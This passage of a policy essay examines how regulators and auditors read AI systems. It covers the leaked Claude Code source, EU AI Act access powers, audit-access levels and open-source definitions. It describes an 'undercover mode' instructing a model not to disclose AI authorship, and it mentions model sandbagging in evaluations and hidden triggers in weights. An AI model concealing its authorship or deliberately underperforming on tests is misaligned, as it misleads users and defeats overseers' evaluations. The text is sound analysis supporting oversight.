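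The 2023 release had this problem too, since a neural network already made the predictions. But readers could at least see from the hand-written inputs what kinds of information the network was using. Mackenzie's remark that standard machine learning code is rarely opaque fits the 2026 release well. Its files are shorter and cleaner than the 2023 files, but people learned less from them about why a given post appears.

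### What Claude Code's source showed

Hua and Raley expected the code around a model to be where critics would find readable decisions, and an accident in 2026 allowed a large test of this. On 31 March, Anthropic released a version of Claude Code, its programming assistant, with a source map, a debugging file that links the compressed code a company ships to the code its programmers wrote. Readers could therefore recover the original files. The release did not expose the weights of any Claude model.

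Nearly everything in those files is ancillary code. It determines which files the model can access, which commands need the user's permission, and what text the model receives along with the user's request. Readers soon found a pattern that searched users' messages for swearing and complaints. The program recorded matches in its usage statistics, though someone who saw only the pattern might think it made the assistant change its manner to suit angry customers. As with the blacklist in This Word Does Not Exist, readers had to check what the program did with a match.

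A feature named "undercover mode" attracted more suspicion. When Anthropic's staff used the tool on public projects, the mode instructed the model to keep internal code names out of its contributions and not to mention that an AI had written them. Because the instructions cover both kinds of information, they can be read as a precaution against leaks or as concealment of AI authorship. Tracing shows when the program adds these instructions, but it can't show which purpose mattered more to the people who wrote them.

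The files also contained unfinished features behind feature flags, including an assistant that would keep working in the background. Readers could learn from these what Anthropic was trying out, but not which features customers had.

On the whole, the episode supports Hua and Raley. Readers without access to the model learned a good deal about what its makers wanted the product to do and what they were worried about. But much of this ancillary code consists of English instructions to the model, a kind of code that hardly existed when GPT-2 came out. AI Dungeon's source code determines what happens when its filter finds a forbidden word, whereas if Claude Code's source contains an instruction not to mention something, it determines only that the model receives that instruction. These instructions are the easiest parts of the program to interpret, but their effects are among the hardest to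 trace because whether the model obeys depends on its weights.

### Matching the question to the material

Overseers choose a reading based on the question they want to answer. The table is based on these cases and the earlier work with weights and repeated training runs.

| Overseer's question | Material that helps | Reading required | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the reward code see text it should not have seen? | Reward code and samples of its input | Procedural, with a test that changes only that text | How far the error changed the model |
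| Was this a mistake or a decision? | Plans, comments, messages and earlier versions | Textual | Motives that nobody wrote down |
| What did a training error do to behaviour? | Records of actions and reasoning, ideally from runs with and without the error | Measurement, guided by a procedural reading of the error | Behaviour in situations that nobody tested |
| Why did a finished model's answers suddenly get worse? | Serving code, compiler, settings and logs | Procedural, including running the code | Whether other faults remain |
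| What does a ranking system favour? | Formula, multipliers and accompanying notes | Procedural and textual | Why the trained model predicts a given reaction |
| What is a product meant to do or hide? | Application code and instructions to the model | Textual, then procedural to check that the code is in use | Whether the model follows the instructions |
| Did a developer train on the data it declared? | Training code, data, seed and saved weights | Procedural, by repeating training steps exactly | What the finished model will do |
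| How did a model reach a particular answer? | Weights and internal activity | Reverse engineering, with interventions | Whether the same account holds for other inputs |

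## What regulators and auditors are allowed to read

Anthropic's engineers could trace the faults in their serving software because they had all of it. An outside regulator or auditor has to obtain the material first, often from a company that would prefer to keep it private. The European Union's AI Act sets different conditions for access to documents, training data, source code and weights.

### What the AI Act lets authorities demand

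The Act's heaviest duties fall on developers of high-risk systems, such as programs that screen job applicants or AI safety components in medical devices. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products on sale, enforce most of these duties. In the European Commission's online edition of the Act, *Article 74* gives them full access to a developer's documentation and to its training, validation and test data, as far as their task requires. They can see source code only if they make a reasoned request, need the code to judge whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, and have exhausted checks based on the data and documents or found them insufficient.

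Some high-risk systems also need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that certifies products before sale. Under *Annex VII*, it can examine the data, demand more tests and run its own. If all other reasonable means prove insufficient, it can also request the trained model, "including its relevant parameters", which covers the weights. Annex VII doesn't mention source code, which market surveillance authorities can request as a last resort under a separate provision. That provision doesn't mention weights, though the authorities' general powers over products may fill some of the gap. Developers of most hiring and credit systems assess their own products, so no notified body examines them.

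Leaving the code until last has a practical weakness, because an authority can't easily show that tests are insufficient to find a fault it doesn't know about. If a hiring model performs normally on every test, the authority has no reason to ask for the training code, even if that code contains a mistake.

General-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, have separate rules. Under *Article 92*, the Commission can evaluate a model if the developer's documents leave its compliance in doubt or if the Commission wants to investigate EU-wide risks. It can request access through an API, the interface that other programs use to send requests to a model, or through other technical means, "including source code". The article doesn't mention weights, but *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* lists them, along with source code, hosting infrastructure, the ability to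 inspect and modify the system's state while it runs, and any access that the developer's employees have. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, did not change the wording of the three access provisions (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It postponed the high-risk requirements, and *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* (ai-act-law.eu) gives the new dates.

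| Provision | Who gets access | Material | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 74(13) | Market surveillance authorities | Source code of high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 |
| Annex VII, point 4.5 | Notified bodies | Trained models and parameters of high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 92 | The Commission | General-purpose models, including source code | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk requirements | – | – | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

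Authorities therefore already have the powers over high-risk systems, but they have little to test until December 2027. Even then, most systems already on the market will have to meet the requirements only if their developers change the design significantly.

The Omnibus also made the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, the only supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI in very large online platforms. The Office has the national authorities' powers, including access to source code. A company may decline a simple request, but defying a formal decision can lead to daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily income or turnover. The Office supervises X's ranking system, but it can't use its source code power there because social media feeds aren't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

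Before August 2026 the Commission depended on developers to cooperate voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to a cybersecurity model, while Anthropic had made no such offer for Claude Mythos after four or five meetings. In late August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* treats these as the end of a grace period. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some of the requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluations. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. An evaluation under Article 92 would be a further step.

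### Whether overseers need the source code

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey et al., 2017) argues that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that an automated process is fair. Disclosure is insufficient partly because even experts miss faults when they read code, and because a published program doesn't show whether it made a particular decision. An airline passenger selected for a search may still wonder whether the rule or an official chose them. With machine learning, the paper adds, source code "teaches a reviewer very little", since it shows the learning method but not the rule learned from the data.

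Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosure is unnecessary because cryptography can establish procedural regularity, which means that an office applied the same announced rules to everyone. They propose tools of this kind for the US diversity visa lottery. Before such a draw, the office would publish a hash of its program and another of a secret random number. It could not change either one later without changing the hash. After the draw, it could give each applicant a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation showing that the committed program and number produced the applicant's result, without revealing either one. The draw should also mix in randomness that the office doesn't control, or the office could choose a favourable number in advance.

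These tools can work for weights too. A bank could publish a hash of its network's weights and later prove that the same network judged every applicant, provided it also fixed the order of the arithmetic. But the proof would not reveal what rule the network applies. Kroll and colleagues accept that a consistently applied rule can still be a bad one. For some systems, they would also prove a chosen property, such as that a program ignores an applicant's sex. Nobody has an exact formula for "does not mislead the user", so there is no equivalent proof that a chatbot has this property.

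Proving that a program has a certain property may not rule out discrimination. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replied that the causes of bias often lie in broader social processes and not in the code. Suppose a lender approves everyone in the north of a city and refuses everyone in the south. If 80 percent of one ethnic group and 30 percent of another live in the north, their approval rates are 80 and 30 percent. The lender could truthfully prove that its program never reads anyone's ethnicity. An overseer would find the difference by comparing results between the groups, which requires data about the applicants but not the source code.

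Kroll and colleagues are right that source code is insufficient for understanding trained systems, but saying that reviewers learn "very little" from it is too strong. Readers of X's 2026 code could tell that the network scores each post independently of the other candidates, whatever its weights are. Kroll and colleagues are also right that disclosure is unnecessary in many cases. Samples of the code's inputs could have revealed even Anthropic's reward-code error. But collecting those samples requires access to the training system, which cryptographic proofs about the finished model do not provide.

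### Three levels of access for auditors

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors should get more than a finished model to query. They distinguish three kinds of access, each allowing a different kind of reading.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The system's outputs for chosen inputs | Tests of behaviour |
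| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients | Reverse engineering, stronger attacks and fine-tuning |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documentation, data and the developer's own test results | Textual and procedural reading, and better-aimed tests |

Access to a model's weights helps an auditor find weaknesses for the same reason it helps an attacker. Suppose a simple spam filter lets through any message that contains one secret word from a vocabulary of 50,000. An auditor who can only send messages may have to try every word, or about 1.25 billion pairs if the secret is a pair of words. An auditor with the weights can sort them and find the secret word by its large negative weight. A neural network's weights aren't labelled by word, but an auditor can use them to calculate gradients, which show which small changes to an input would move the output most. This makes the search much faster,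 although it can still miss a well-hidden trigger.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access. Querying a system gives direct evidence about it, and auditors can use the same method whatever is inside. Unlike Casper and colleagues, the paper includes source code and the training procedure in white-box access. An audit report that mentions "white-box access" therefore needs to list what the auditors received.

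Black-box test results reflect real use only if the model behaves the same way when tested. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026), who works for the Future of Life Institute, argues for access to weights. He cites an April 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging" (a model deliberately doing badly on a test). It also had only limited access to information it needed to interpret the results. But by Uuk's own account, METR needed the model's internal reasoning to detect sandbagging, and a developer can share that text without sharing any weights.

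Uuk also cites a January 2026 survey by Charnock and colleagues, which found that outside evaluators usually get only black-box access. There is therefore little evidence yet of what they would find with deeper access. The best evidence for granting it comes from faults that Anthropic found in its own serving software and reward code. Both cases support access to code and development records more directly than access to weights.

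### Trade secrets and stolen weights

In April 2026, during the Commission's consultation on its draft implementing regulation, industry groups objected to the access it proposed. BSA (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, asked the Commission to remove access to source code and third-party access to weights from the draft. It argued that source code would add nothing useful and that competitors might obtain it. The first claim is doubtful, because a reader could find a fault like Anthropic's in training code.

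BSA's objection about weights is better. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run it, fine-tune it and use it for other purposes, and each extra copy is another that could be stolen. BSA cites a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND that lists 38 ways of attacking stored weights. BSA also expects governments with weaker security to demand access to weights once the EU has it.

An evaluator doesn't have to take a copy away, however. BSA itself suggests secure computing environments that remain in the developer's custody, and Casper and colleagues also propose technical, physical and legal safeguards. Evaluators could reverse engineer a model in such an environment if they could read and change its activations. But BSA also wanted to let them inspect the system's state but not modify it, because it feared changes to a live model. This would rule out the experiments that make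 reverse engineering credible, such as swapping Texas features for California ones. Evaluators could instead run these experiments on a separate copy within the developer's environment, which would still protect customers.

The draft also let the Commission require developers to turn off logging of its access. CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), from another industry association, objected that companies need logs to detect intruders and to meet their legal duty to protect models. Uuk supported the power because a company that could watch the tests might adapt its model to them. Both concerns are reasonable, and a log that the developer can open only after the evaluation would address much of both.

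The final regulation kept access to source code and weights, and the power to modify the system's state, but the Commission added limits. Access must suit the aims of the evaluation, and the Commission can have logging switched off only as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require. Developers can raise reasoned concerns about the outside experts the Commission appoints, who must commit to confidentiality and security rules.

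A company might also argue that disclosure is pointless because nobody can understand its model. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) dispute this argument because even inscrutable algorithms allow some kinds of disclosure. A developer can hand over its multipliers, its training records and the instructions it gives the model, even if no one can explain the weights.

### What counts as the source of a trained model

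The implementing regulation lists source code and weights separately, but open source developers disagree about whether the "source" of a trained model is only its code. The GNU General Public License, a widely used software licence, defines source code as the preferred form of a work for making changes to it. For an ordinary program, that is the text the programmers wrote. For a trained model, it could be the weights, which a developer can fine-tune, or the training data, which a developer can change before training again.

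The Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition of open source AI requires developers to share the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. Developers must say where others can get any data that is public or for sale, but they don't have to release data they can't legally share, such as medical records.

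Critics, including the Free Software Foundation and the Software Freedom Conservancy, want developers to release the training data itself. They argue that without it, users can't fully study or change the trained system. The Open Source Initiative replies that under that requirement, privacy and copyright law would keep many useful systems from qualifying as open source. The Foundation accepts that there can be good moral reasons to withhold medical data, but it still wouldn't call the resulting system free.

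Someone with only the weights can reverse engineer and fine-tune the model. A description of the training data also allows a textual reading of what the developer chose to collect and leave out, though the reader has to trust the description. Someone with the data itself can look for the examples behind a fault, remove them and retrain the model. If the developer also makes the training exactly repeatable, as OPEN-1B's developers did, outsiders can check that the declared data produced the weights.

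"Substantially equivalent" is also a vague standard. A rebuilt model could match the original's average score and still fail on different inputs, as happened among McCoy and colleagues' 100 models. An auditor who wants to know how a particular model behaves therefore needs that model's weights.

In the EU, national authorities can see the training data for high-risk systems before they can ask for any code. For general-purpose models, the Commission's list of possible access includes code and weights but not training data. The list is open-ended, however, and employee-level access could include training data.
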